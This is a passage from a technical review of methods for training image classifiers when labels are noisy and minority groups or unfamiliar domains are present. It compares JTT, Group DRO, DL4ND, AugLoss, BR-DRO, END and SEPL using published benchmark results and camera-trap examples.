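Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, tested JTT on randomly flipped labels:

| Worst-group accuracy (%), 2022 | No added noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| CelebA, ERM | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
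| CelebA, JTT | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |

A score of 2.7% is far below chance, so the model has learned something systematically wrong. The model's average accuracy on Waterbirds at 30% noise was 10.7%, roughly what it would score by always predicting the bird type that doesn't match the background. In a small simulation with 20% random labels, JTT also fitted the minority group and ignored the majority. Both results are consistent with the reversal in the worked example.

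The lowest scores probably overstate how badly a carefully tuned JTT would do. Setting λ to 1 turns JTT back into ERM, so a search that included this value and used correctly labelled validation data should not score far below ERM. Oh and colleagues kept the experimental set-up of earlier papers, which had used cleaner labels. The CelebA result at 20% noise also had a standard deviation of 36 points across runs.

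In a more recent comparison, Jo and colleagues report a large drop in accuracy but not a collapse. The worst-group accuracy of AFR, another loss-based method, fell from 88.3% to 52.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise.

The same conflict arises when an attacker plants poisoned examples in the training data to control what the model later predicts. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Kaya (2025) found that group-robustness methods amplified the poison along with the minority examples, and in one case raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Defences that removed suspicious examples also removed minority examples, and in one case lowered group robustness from 55% to 41%. Combining the two kinds of method did not resolve the trade-off.

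### Group DRO and a noisy group

Group labels don't remove the conflict, because Group DRO trains on the group with the highest loss, and wrong labels can be what makes a group's loss the highest. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) used Group DRO to train a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. The same rule linked inputs to labels in all three groups, but they flipped 20% of the training labels in the first group.

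Group DRO put all its weight on the noisy group because label noise limits how far that group's loss can fall. When 20% of labels are randomly flipped, even a model that has learned the true rule can't get its expected cross-entropy below −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. The loss on the clean groups can fall towards zero, and once it is below 0.50, the noisy group has the highest loss however good the model becomes, unless the model is large enough to memorize the flipped labels.

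The worst group's test loss was 0.35 with Group DRO and 0.25 with CGD, the alternative Piratla and colleagues propose. CGD favours groups whose training steps also lower the loss on other groups. In a similar test with MNIST digits and a deep network, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% for Group DRO and 88.8% for CGD. The damage is modest, perhaps because all the groups share one rule, which a model can still learn from the noisy group alone.

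Piratla and colleagues also found that Group DRO did worse than ERM in four of five evaluations on WILDS. Most of those differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the experiments did not measure how much noise each group contained, so the results are weak evidence that noise made Group DRO worse. In the fifth evaluation, on toxic online comments, Group DRO scored 70.0% and ERM 56.0%.

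Methods that upweight individual examples have a similar weakness. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) traced the poor and unstable results of these methods on large datasets partly to outliers, including mislabeled examples.

### Telling an unfamiliar domain from a wrong label

Under domain shift, noisy-label methods can wrongly treat a whole domain as noise. Wang and colleagues examined this with RotatedMNIST, in which each domain contains handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. They used four angles from 0° to 45° and 30% label noise between easily confused digits, such as 1 and 7.

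Many noise detectors compare an example's features with the average features of its labelled class. For this to work across domains, a 7 rotated by 45° must be closer to the average upright 7 than an upright 1 mislabelled as a 7 is. Wang and colleagues trained a network with ERM and measured both distances. The two ranges overlapped considerably, so no single cut-off could remove the mislabelled digits and keep the rotated ones.

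One response would be to discard everything in the overlap. To see how that would affect a classifier, they trained a support vector machine, whose boundary depends only on certain examples, called support vectors. Over 20% of the support vectors lay in the overlap, so discarding it would remove that share of the examples that determine the boundary, even if support vectors are no more common there than elsewhere.

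Wang and colleagues found this overlap when they averaged over all the examples in each class and domain, including the mislabelled ones. When they averaged only over examples with low loss early in training, the two ranges separated. Their method, DL4ND, builds on this result. Low loss can therefore identify reliable reference examples even where high loss is a poor reason to reject the others.

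### Adding noise detection to a domain-generalization method

Wang and colleagues then tested combinations of existing methods on real images. SAGM and SWAD steer training towards solutions whose loss barely changes when the weights change slightly, and together they were the strongest domain-generalization method on VLCS. UNICON selects examples to treat as clean and relabels others that it flags as possibly mislabeled.

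On VLCS, UNICON's clean set came mostly from LabelMe, one of the four photo collections, while it marked most of SUN09, another collection, as noise. Relabelling then introduced new errors in the domain that was harder to learn. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by relabelling the same share of examples in every domain. They ran the same comparison on CHAMMI-CP, a set of microscope images of cells with more label noise and smaller shifts than VLCS:

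| Accuracy (%) | VLCS, ID | VLCS, OOD | VLCS, average | CHAMMI-CP, ID | CHAMMI-CP, OOD | CHAMMI-CP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICON alone | 89.9 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 76.7 | 42.0 | 59.4 |
| SAGM+SWAD alone | 91.4 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 78.3 | 41.5 | 59.9 |
| SAGM+SWAD with UNICON | 87.8 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 75.4 | 43.3 | 59.3 |
| The same, balanced by domain | 89.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 46.3 | 61.6 |

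On VLCS, the combination did worse than either method alone. Balancing recovered 2.8 of the 4.2 points lost, which suggests that the skewed selection caused much of the drop, but the result was still below SAGM+SWAD alone. On CHAMMI-CP, the balanced combination was the best of the four on average. Its OOD accuracy was 4.8 points higher than that of SAGM+SWAD alone, and its ID accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

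Balancing also has a weakness when noise rates differ between domains. If 5% of the labels are wrong at one camera and 35% at another, relabelling 20% at each risks changing many correct labels at the first and misses many errors at the second. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the remaining loss on VLCS to the fact that UNICON still compares examples within a single domain, where a shared background or colour can make a wrong label look right.

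The drop of 4.2 points is also the largest among the combinations tested on VLCS. Adding UNICON to MIRO, another domain-generalization method, changed the average from 86.4% to 86.6%. Adding ELR, which limits memorization through a penalty instead of selecting examples, raised SWAD from 88.5% to 90.0% but lowered ERM++ from 88.7% to 87.6%. So combining the two kinds of method doesn't always hurt performance, and results for one pair are weak evidence about another.

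### When is the conflict mild?

Low noise makes it safer to upweight high-loss examples, but no safer to discard them. In the worked example's set-up, with noise rate η and a minority that makes up a share m of the data, the high-loss set contains a share η(1 − m) of mislabelled majority examples and m(1 − η) of correctly labelled minority examples. The mislabelled examples outnumber the correctly labelled ones exactly when η is greater than m. With a 5% minority, the 2% noise in pooled Snapshot Serengeti labels would give 19 wrong labels and 49 correct ones per 1,000 examples, so most of the upweighted examples would be correctly labelled. The 15% noise in single volunteers' answers would give about 143 wrong and 43 correct. In both cases, discarding the high-loss set would remove all the correctly labelled minority examples.

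Wrong labels and rare examples have different losses only if the model has learned enough of the real feature to fit the minority. Two clear clusters of losses aren't enough, since the worked example has those too. If the model classified 80% of the minority correctly, discarding the high-loss examples would remove 99 of the 100 wrong labels and only 9 of the 45 correctly labeled minority examples.

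The type of noise also matters. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, a network trained by Li, Socher and Hoi had already fitted many of the wrong labels, and most losses were close to zero. They had to add a penalty for confident predictions before DivideMix could separate the correct labels from the wrong ones.

Differences in how losses change during training may also help distinguish mislabeled examples from minority ones. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) upweights the highest-loss examples in each batch while training on CIFAR-10. At 10% and 20% symmetric noise, this still worked better than upweighting random examples. The paper attributes this to mislabeled examples having erratic losses, while minority examples have steadily high losses and so are selected more consistently. The experiment had no marked minority groups,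 so it didn't test this explanation directly.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) found that averaging a model's predictions over all epochs was usually a reliable way to find wrong labels. But if the explanation above is right, a correctly labelled minority example with a steadily high loss would look as suspicious after averaging as a mislabelled one.

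When the domains are equally hard to learn, selecting examples by loss removes a similar share of correct labels from each domain, so the domains' proportions stay roughly the same. Equal difficulty matters more than equal size, because a large domain that the model learns slowly can still lose most of its examples.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a trusted set of carefully labelled examples with known groups, and weights each training example by its effect on the model's performance on that set. Almost all the mislabelled minority examples received weights near zero, while most of the correctly labelled minority examples received more weight than majority examples. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly even when up to 40% of the labels outside the trusted set were wrong.

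## What can be done with the noisy training set alone?

A high loss can mean either that the label is wrong or that the example is rare but correctly labeled. Without trusted data, a method has to rely on an assumption about how these two cases differ. The five methods below rely on different assumptions, and each fails when its assumption is false.

### AugLoss: a robust loss with augmented images

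AugLoss, the method of Otstot and colleagues, does not look for wrong labels at all. It trains on every example, but it limits the influence of any one label and teaches the model to give the same answer for altered versions of a photo. For a photo with recorded label y, the training objective is

L = ℓ(p_orig, y) + λ JS(p_orig, p_aug1, p_aug2)

Here p_orig is the model's set of class probabilities for the original photo, and p_aug1 and p_aug2 are its probabilities for two altered copies. AugMix makes each copy by sending the photo through three chains of random operations, such as rotation and contrast changes, and blending the results with the original.

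JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. If p_mix is their mean, then

JS = (1/3)[KL(p_orig‖p_mix) + KL(p_aug1‖p_mix) + KL(p_aug2‖p_mix)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Otstot and colleagues set λ to 12, as the original AugMix paper did.

Suppose the model gives "wildebeest" a probability of 0.9 for the original photo and 0.7 and 0.5 for the two copies, with the rest going to "buffalo". The mean is 0.7 and the divergence is 0.068, so the consistency term adds 12 × 0.068 ≈ 0.81 to the loss. It adds the same amount whether the volunteer recorded a wildebeest or a buffalo, because the formula contains no label. A wrong label can still cause harm indirectly by changing p_orig, which the predictions for the copies then have to match.

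### How a bounded loss limits a wrong label

The label enters only through ℓ, so this is where AugLoss uses a robust loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, and p_k the probability that it gives to class k. Otstot and colleagues tried three alternatives to cross-entropy, which is −ln p:

| Loss | Formula | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | −(1 − p)^γ ln p | None |
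| α-loss | [α/(α − 1)] × [1 − p^(1 − 1/α)] | α/(α − 1) for α above 1 |
| NCE+RCE | β₁ (ln p / Σ_k ln p_k) + β₂ × 4(1 − p) | β₁ + 4β₂ |

NCE divides the cross-entropy for the given label by the sum of the cross-entropies for all possible labels, so the normalized losses add up to 1. RCE is a multiple of the mean absolute error. Both therefore have the symmetry that in theory protects a loss against random labels.

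What moves the model during training is the slope of the loss, not its size. The table compares cross-entropy with two of the losses, at the settings that Otstot and colleagues used with AugMix on CIFAR-10 (α = 2 and γ = 5). The pull is the rate at which the loss falls as the model raises its score for the recorded label:

| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy, loss | Cross-entropy, pull | α-loss, loss | α-loss, pull | Focal, loss | Focal, pull |
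|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 | 1.72 | 0.14 | 3.54 | 1.24 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 9.21 | 1.00 |

Suppose a training set has 900 correctly labelled photos and 100 mislabelled ones, and the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 and each wrong label 0.02. With cross-entropy, the wrong labels have a total pull of 98 and the correct labels 90. With the α-loss, the wrong labels have a total pull of 14 and the correct labels 85.

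The focal loss has no upper limit, and its gradient is larger than cross-entropy's when a label has a probability of 0.02. But the gradient almost vanishes once the probability reaches 0.5, so training does little to make the model confident in any label, including a wrong one. That may be why the focal loss helps with noisy labels in practice.

Using a bounded loss means assuming that a label is probably wrong if the model gives it a very low probability. This assumption fails for a buffalo on dry grass if the model has learned to associate buffalo with water, and the correct label then also has a pull of only 0.14. Oh and colleagues tested generalized cross-entropy, a close relative of the α-loss, on CelebA with 30% of the labels flipped. It raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 92.0%, but worst-group accuracy only from 48.5% to 52.6%, which is still close to guessing.

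### AugLoss on corrupted images

Otstot and colleagues trained networks on noisy CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested them on versions of the same datasets with the 15 standard corruptions. The table shows the average error over those corruptions:

| Error (%) on corrupted images | CIFAR-10, no added noise | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric noise | CIFAR-10N, about 40% noise | Tiny ImageNet, 40% symmetric noise |
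|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.6 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 65.3 |
| α-loss | 28.4 | 35.2 | 39.9 | 61.6 |
| AugMix with cross-entropy | 12.6 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 49.2 |
| AugMix with α-loss | 12.6 | 15.1 | 21.3 | 46.0 |

The gains from the two remedies are roughly additive here. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the α-loss alone reduces error by 15.8 points and AugMix alone by 24.5. Together they reduce it by 35.8 points, close to the sum of 40.3. On CIFAR-10N, they reduce error by 28.0 points together, and their separate gains sum to 28.8.

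AugMix also reduces the harm from label noise. With cross-entropy training and 40% symmetric noise, it lowered the error on *uncorrupted* CIFAR-10 images from 28.2% to 18.3%, probably because the consistency term makes wrong labels harder to memorize. To fit a photo's wrong label, the model would have to predict that label for two altered copies too, so memorizing the photo's exact pixels would not be enough.

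None of the three losses is best everywhere, even with AugMix:

| Error (%) on corrupted images, with AugMix | Cross-entropy | Focal | NCE+RCE | α-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, about 9% noise | 15.4 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, about 18% noise | 18.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, about 40% noise | 29.7 | 24.3 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-100, no added noise | 37.8 | 36.1 | 41.5 | 37.7 |
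| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric noise | 51.7 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 44.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric noise | 49.6 | 45.5 | 46.5 | 45.7 |

NCE+RCE is the safest choice for very noisy human labels but loses almost four points on CIFAR-100 when the labels are clean. The focal loss does best on asymmetric CIFAR-100 noise but does no better than cross-entropy on symmetric noise at the same rate. Otstot and colleagues suggest choosing a loss according to how well one knows the noise rate, and using NCE+RCE when the true rate may be higher than expected. That advice is based mainly on results at the three noise levels of CIFAR-10N.

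These errors are probably somewhat lower than a user would get. Otstot and colleagues tuned each loss under 20% symmetric noise and kept the settings with the lowest error on the corrupted images. A user without data from the test distribution can't choose settings this way.

AugLoss also assumes that the random operations resemble the coming shift and don't change the correct label. It works well on fog and blur because they are similar enough to AugMix's operations. Images from a camera in a new reserve differ in vegetation, animals and the animals' distance from the lens, which rotations and contrast changes can't imitate. The CIFAR tests also contain no minority groups, so they can't show how the bounded loss affects rare examples.

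### DL4ND: checking a label against other domains

Wang and colleagues detect wrong labels using the domain each example came from, which many projects already know. Their method, DL4ND (Domain Labels for Noise Detection), assumes that a wrong label often looks plausible only within its own domain. For example, a wildebeest mislabeled as a buffalo can resemble buffalo photographed at the same waterhole because both photos contain mud, but it doesn't resemble buffalo photographed on open grass.

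The method has five steps:

1. **Warm up.** Train on all the recorded labels for a short time, with ERM or any domain-generalization method, and stop before the network starts to memorize wrong labels.
2. **Split by loss.** Fit a Gaussian mixture with two components to the losses. Treat the examples in the low-loss component as correctly labelled and keep their labels fixed from then on.
3. **Average the features.** For every combination of class and domain, average the network's features over the low-loss examples. This gives one reference point for buffalo at camera A, one for buffalo at camera B, and so on.
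4. **Relabel.** Compare each high-loss example with the reference points of all the *other* domains, and give it the class of the nearest one.
5. **Continue training** on the updated labels.

In symbols, an example x from domain i receives the label

ŷ = the class c of the reference point g_{c,j} closest to f(x), over all classes c and all domains j ≠ i

where f(x) stands for the features of x and closeness is measured by the angle between feature vectors (cosine distance).

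Suppose a volunteer has recorded the wildebeest at the waterhole as a buffalo. Its distance from the average buffalo at that camera is 0.20 and from the average wildebeest there 0.25, so a comparison within the camera would confirm the error. At the grassland camera, the distances are 0.55 for buffalo and 0.40 for wildebeest. DL4ND therefore changes the label to wildebeest. (The numbers are invented.)

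DivideMix splits the losses in a similar way but relabels the high-loss examples with the network's own predictions. In DL4ND, a high loss only triggers a check, so a rare but correctly labelled example, such as a photo in an unusual style, keeps its label if its nearest reference point has the same class.

### Gains and losses with DL4ND

On RotatedMNIST with 30% noise, Wang and colleagues tested DL4ND against a simpler version that averages all examples and compares digits only within their own domain. After relabelling, 98.1% of the labels were correct with DL4ND and 75.7% with the simpler version. OOD accuracy was 97.8% with DL4ND and 87.9% with the simpler version.

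Real images are harder. The next table shows how accuracy changes when DL4ND is added to two domain-generalization methods, with some training labels artificially changed to similar classes. DomainNet is a large collection of web images with 345 classes.

| Change in accuracy (points) | SAGM, ID | SAGM, OOD | ERM++, ID | ERM++, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, 20% noise | +4.7 | +2.6 | −1.9 | +2.8 |
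| Office-Home, 40% noise | +7.3 | +3.0 | −0.4 | +4.1 |
| TerraIncognita, 20% noise | −1.1 | +3.1 | −2.9 | −1.8 |
| TerraIncognita, 40% noise | +2.3 | +1.9 | +0.9 | +6.9 |
| DomainNet, 40% noise | +9.2 | +8.7 | +8.7 | +7.3 |

OOD accuracy rose in nine of the ten comparisons and ID accuracy in six. Both fell only for ERM++ on the camera-trap photos of TerraIncognita with 20% noise, where ID accuracy dropped from 75.9% to 73.0% and OOD accuracy from 45.0% to 43.2%. SAGM with DL4ND reached 43.5% OOD accuracy in the same setting, so plain ERM++, without noise detection, had the highest OOD accuracy of the four methods.

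Wang and colleagues don't explain this drop, but they observe that the benefit grows with the noise rate. This would be expected if relabelling introduces some errors of its own, since those errors matter more when there are few wrong labels to correct. Even at 40% noise on TerraIncognita, only 74.3% of the relabelling was correct, although that was ten points better than with comparisons inside one domain.

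The gains are larger when the starting point is ordinary ERM. On Office-Home, 20% noise lowered ERM's OOD accuracy from 65.6% to 59.6%, and DL4ND raised it back to 64.7%. The largest gain was on the same dataset with 60% symmetric noise, where OOD accuracy rose from 40.3% to 52.6%.

With natural noise, DL4ND's results depend on the dataset. On VLCS, it raised ERM++'s ID accuracy from 90.9% to 95.4% and its OOD accuracy from 86.6% to 89.0%. On the cell images of CHAMMI-CP, it left ERM++'s accuracy almost unchanged. For SAGM+SWAD on the same images, it raised OOD accuracy from 41.5% to 47.3% but lowered ID accuracy from 78.3% to 76.6%.

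### Which parts of DL4ND matter

Wang and colleagues also replaced one part of the method at a time. The scores are averages of ID and OOD accuracy, with SAGM+SWAD as the underlying method:

| Average accuracy (%) | VLCS | CHAMMI-CP |
|---|---|---|
| SAGM+SWAD alone | 89.5 | 59.9 |
| With DL4ND | 90.3 | 61.9 |
| Discarding suspects instead of relabelling them | 87.8 | 59.0 |
| Comparing within the same domain | 88.2 | 58.8 |
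| Averaging over all examples, not just low-loss ones | 87.6 | 59.7 |

All three reduced versions did worse than SAGM+SWAD alone, so a team that implements only part of DL4ND could get worse results than if it had left DL4ND out. The pattern is less clear with ERM++ on CHAMMI-CP, where discarding suspect samples scored 58.9% and the full method scored 58.6%.

The length of the warm-up can matter too. On PACS with SAGM, 600 or 1,000 steps raised OOD accuracy from 85.3% to almost 89%, but 300 steps gave no improvement. On TerraIncognita with 20% noise, the gain was about three points at 1,200 steps, the best length, but less than one point at 1,000 or 1,500. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the length with a validation set. If the labels in that set are as noisy as the rest, differences this small will be hard to see.

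### When other domains repeat the mistake

DL4ND needs labeling errors to differ between domains. If volunteers at every camera record wildebeest at dusk as buffalo, the network learns this like any other pattern, and the wrong labels have low losses. The mislabeled images then become part of the reference points for buffalo at every camera, so comparing cameras confirms the mistake.

VLCS contains something similar. Wang and colleagues counted questionable labels in its four collections and found many "chair" photos that also show people or cars. They found 61 among the 89 chair photos in LabelMe, 186 among 1,036 in SUN09, 145 among 428 in VOC2007 and none among 118 in Caltech. DL4ND still improved accuracy on VLCS, so an error that occurs in most of the domains need not make the method fail, but it leaves fewer clean reference points.

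A simpler failure occurs when a class appears in only one domain. Suppose only one camera records leopards. No other camera has a reference point for leopards, so step 4 must label every high-loss leopard photo as another animal. The method would correct labels for common species but mislabel rare local ones, which are often the species a conservation project cares about most.

### BR-DRO: reweighting only groups with a simple description

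Methods such as Just Train Twice need no domain labels, but they may upweight any set of high-loss examples, including a random collection of mislabelled ones. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) restricts which sets a method can upweight. It assumes that real minority groups share a simple feature, such as a grass background or poor light, while mislabelled examples have nothing in common.

The method, BR-DRO, trains two models against each other. The learner is the classifier. The adversary gives each example a weight w between 0 and 1 and is rewarded for putting high weights on examples that the learner gets wrong:

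- The learner minimizes the average of w × ℓ.
- The adversary maximizes the average of w × (ℓ − t), minus a penalty for its own complexity.

Losses above the threshold t count as high. Without the penalty, the adversary could give a weight of 1 to every example above the threshold, mislabelled or not. With the penalty, the adversary has to be a simple function of the learner's features and the recorded label. In one version, the adversary is a single linear layer with a penalty on large parameters. In another, it is a small network that can pass only limited information from input to output, and this limit is the "bitrate" in the name.

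An adversary limited to a few bits can describe the set of all photos with a grass background, because one short rule picks them out. But if 95 photos among 950 are mislabelled at random, nothing in the photos sets them apart, so the adversary would have to list them. Specifying which 95 takes about 440 bits, far more than the adversary has.

This argument is weaker because the adversary's input also includes the recorded label. In the earlier worked example, the recorded label conflicted with the spurious feature in every high-loss example, whether the label was right or wrong. The short rule "recorded as buffalo, but no water" selects both correctly labeled and mislabeled examples. A limit on complexity can't separate the two groups unless other simple features distinguish them.

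The experiments are more encouraging than this example. With no added noise, BR-DRO nearly matched Just Train Twice, and it clearly beat CVaR DRO, which upweights the highest-loss examples without any restriction:

| Worst-group accuracy (%), 2023, no added noise | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5 | 64.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| BR-DRO, linear version | 86.4 | 80.4 |
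| Group DRO, with group labels for all training data | 91.1 | 88.4 |

With random label noise added to Waterbirds and CelebA, BR-DRO kept a higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice or CVaR DRO. In an artificial dataset, Just Train Twice mostly upweighted the mislabelled points, while BR-DRO upweighted the minority. BR-DRO's adversary could use only a few features in that test, and no small set of features picked out the mislabelled points, so the dataset satisfied the assumption by design.

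The method fails if the mistakes follow a simple rule. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* acknowledges in its theoretical part that an adversary able to separate the mislabelled points would upweight them and make the learner memorize them. Giving a whole burst of photos the same label produces this kind of error, because "recorded as antelope, but no animal in the frame" is as simple as any description of a real minority.

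BR-DRO also needs some trusted information in practice. Its main results use a validation set with group labels to choose settings, although a validation set with balanced classes was enough on some datasets. It does little for domain shift. On satellite images from later years, its accuracy in the worst region was 32.3%, compared with 32.4% for ERM. On tissue slides from new hospitals, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 70.6% for ERM, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

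### END: selecting by uncertainty instead of loss

Oh and colleagues replace the loss with a quantity that doesn't depend on the recorded label. Predictive entropy measures how undecided the model is:

H(x) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

With two classes, it ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 0.69 for an even split.

Suppose a volunteer has labelled a typical wildebeest photo "buffalo", and the model gives "wildebeest" a probability of 0.98. The loss is 3.91 and the entropy is 0.10. Another photo, correctly labelled, shows a buffalo on dry grass, a background typical of wildebeest photos. The model gives "buffalo" a probability of 0.45, so the loss is 0.80 and the entropy is 0.69. Selecting by loss would choose the mislabelled photo first, while selecting by entropy would choose the rare one.

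The method, called END (Entropy-based Debiasing), trains two networks:

1. The first network looks for rare examples. It uses the mean absolute error, so that it memorizes few wrong labels, and a penalty on confident predictions, so that it stays undecided about unusual photos. It also adds random noise to its training steps, saves its weights at intervals, and averages the predictions of the saved versions.
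2. END calculates the entropy of every training example and selects those with unusually high values.
3. The second network trains on the full dataset plus several copies of the selected examples, with ordinary cross-entropy.

The procedure resembles Just Train Twice, with uncertainty in place of errors as the reason for copying an example.

The theory behind it uses a linear model with two equally common classes and features that take only two values. If annotators flip a share η of the labels at random, the best-fitting weights on the noisy data are the clean-data weights multiplied by 1 − 2η. At 30% noise, every score shrinks to 0.4 times its former size. Because the factor is the same for all scores, the examples with scores closest to zero, which are the most uncertain, are the same with and without noise. Oh and colleagues prove that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain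 examples than in the whole dataset. Wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples.

The theorem proves that the most uncertain examples lack the features typical of their class, but it doesn't distinguish real features from spurious ones. A buffalo with an unusual shape would count the same as a buffalo on dry grass.

On Waterbirds and CelebA with randomly flipped labels, END was much more stable than Just Train Twice, whose worst-group accuracy had dropped below 16% on both datasets at 30% noise. The table compares END with SSA, a method that estimates the missing group labels:

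| Worst-group accuracy (%), 2022 | No added noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, SSA | 88.7 | 87.2 | 80.3 | 74.7 |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| CelebA, SSA | 89.9 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 63.2 |
| CelebA, END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

END loses only one point on Waterbirds between clean labels and 30% noise. SSA is better when the labels are clean, and on Waterbirds it is still better at 10% noise, so END is useful mainly when noise is substantial. END's selection of minority-group examples is far from exact. With 30% noise on Waterbirds, they made up at most 30% of the selected examples, though that is six times their share of the dataset.

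Oh and colleagues also tested END on natural noise, predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The squared error in the worst group of the Davis dataset was 0.79 with END and 0.86 with ERM. Copying the highest-loss examples raised it to 1.20. END's gain over ERM is small compared with the variation between runs, but the harm from copying the highest-loss examples is larger.

### When wrong labels are also the uncertain ones

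The random flips in these tests are the ideal case for END, because they occur equally often in clear and unclear photos. Volunteers make most of their mistakes on dark, distant or blurred animals, and the model is likely to be uncertain about the same photos. Wrong labels would then be more common among the most uncertain examples, and END would copy those mislabeled examples several times. The second network has no protection against this, since it uses plain cross-entropy.

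END can also miss the minority examples entirely. A model that relies completely on the background will confidently classify a buffalo on dry grass as a wildebeest, so the entropy is low and END doesn't select the image. The confidence penalty is meant to prevent this. In a simulation by Oh and colleagues, a network trained with the mean absolute error but no confidence penalty was overconfident about the minority examples, and the selection missed them.

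### Self-Ensemble Post Learning: asking every layer

Self-Ensemble Post Learning, or SEPL, which Lu and Wang published in December 2025, starts from a network that another method has already trained. They noticed that different layers of the network respond to different parts of an image. Early layers are poor classifiers but fit fewer wrong labels, while later layers classify better and fit more of them. SEPL keeps the network fixed and combines what its layers have learned:

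1. Divide the network into six parts and train a small classifier, called a probe, on the output of each.
2. Combine the six probes' predictions with the network's own prediction.
3. Calculate the entropy of the combined prediction for each training example. Remove the labels of the most uncertain examples, but keep the images.
4. Retrain the probes with MixMatch, a method that learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together, and repeat from step 2.
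5. For a new image, combine all seven predictions again.

Lu and Wang combine predictions using the Dawid–Skene algorithm, designed in 1979 for human annotators who disagree. It estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, much like a noise transition matrix, and uses these tables to estimate the true labels. It then uses the new labels to improve the error-rate estimates, and repeats both steps until the labels and error rates stop changing.

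Suppose wildebeest and buffalo are equally common, and that for either class one probe is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The accurate probe predicts wildebeest and the other two predict buffalo. The odds in favour of wildebeest are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1, so the algorithm gives wildebeest a probability of 0.8 and chooses it, whereas a majority vote would choose buffalo.

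Multiplying the odds is correct only if the probes' errors are independent. All the probes read the same network, so they may make the same mistakes, and the combined prediction will then be too confident.

### What SEPL adds to existing methods

Lu and Wang added SEPL to ERM++, the strongest of the existing methods in their comparison:

| OOD accuracy (%), 25% noise | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Skin lesions |
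|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM++ | 82.4 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| ERM++ with SEPL | 83.7 | 78.7 | 67.5 | 69.5 |

Lu and Wang report an improvement of about seven points over ERM on PACS, but 5.7 of those points come from ERM++. Adding SEPL to plain ERM raised PACS accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0%.

Most of that gain comes from how SEPL combines predictions, and little from separating right labels from wrong ones. With ordinary probes and no labels removed, the Dawid–Skene algorithm alone reached 80.1%. Removing uncertain labels and retraining added about one percentage point. A simple average of the predictions scored 75.8%, below the original network, because the weak early layers counted as much as the late ones.

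The comparison covered eight domain-generalization baselines, including ERM, but no method for noisy labels, so it doesn't show whether SEPL would beat AugLoss or DL4ND. SEPL takes less compute to try on an existing model because it trains only the probes.

SEPL also depends on an estimate of the noise rate. Lu and Wang removed the labels from 25% of the examples, which was the true noise rate. Removing close to 25% tended to work best, but removing about 40% also did well in one version of the method, so a rough estimate may be enough.

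The separation assumes that uncertain examples are mislabeled, while END assumes that they are rare. The same dataset can contain both kinds. For the buffalo on dry grass, END would add several copies with the label "buffalo", while SEPL would remove the label and use the model's prediction instead. This does less harm than discarding the photo, but if most layers associate dry grass with wildebeest, the prediction will probably be wrong.

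SEPL can also fail on a clear photo with a wrong label. If all the layers predict wildebeest for a photo that a volunteer recorded as a buffalo, the combined prediction has low entropy. SEPL's rule uses only that entropy and doesn't check whether the prediction agrees with the recorded label, so the photo stays in the labelled set as a buffalo.

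## What does data from the test distribution make possible?

A reference set is a small set of correctly labelled examples that represents the test distribution, such as a few hundred photos from the new camera that experts have checked. Comparing it with the training set can reveal both rare inputs and wrong labels, which makes it easier to tell why an example has a high loss. Unlabelled photos from the new camera are much easier to get, but they can reveal only the rare inputs, not the wrong labels.

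### One weight for both problems

The importance weights described earlier for covariate shift depended only on the input x. With a reference set, they can also depend on the recorded label y:

w(x, y) = p_test(x, y) / p_train(x, y)

Multiplying by w replaces the training distribution with the test distribution, so the weighted average loss on the training data equals the ordinary average loss on the test data:

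E_train[w(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_test[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Including the label allows the same weight to correct labelling errors too, as these invented counts show:

| What the photo shows | Recorded label | Training photos | Photos per 1,000 at the new camera | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildebeest by day | Wildebeest | 400 | 400 | 1 |
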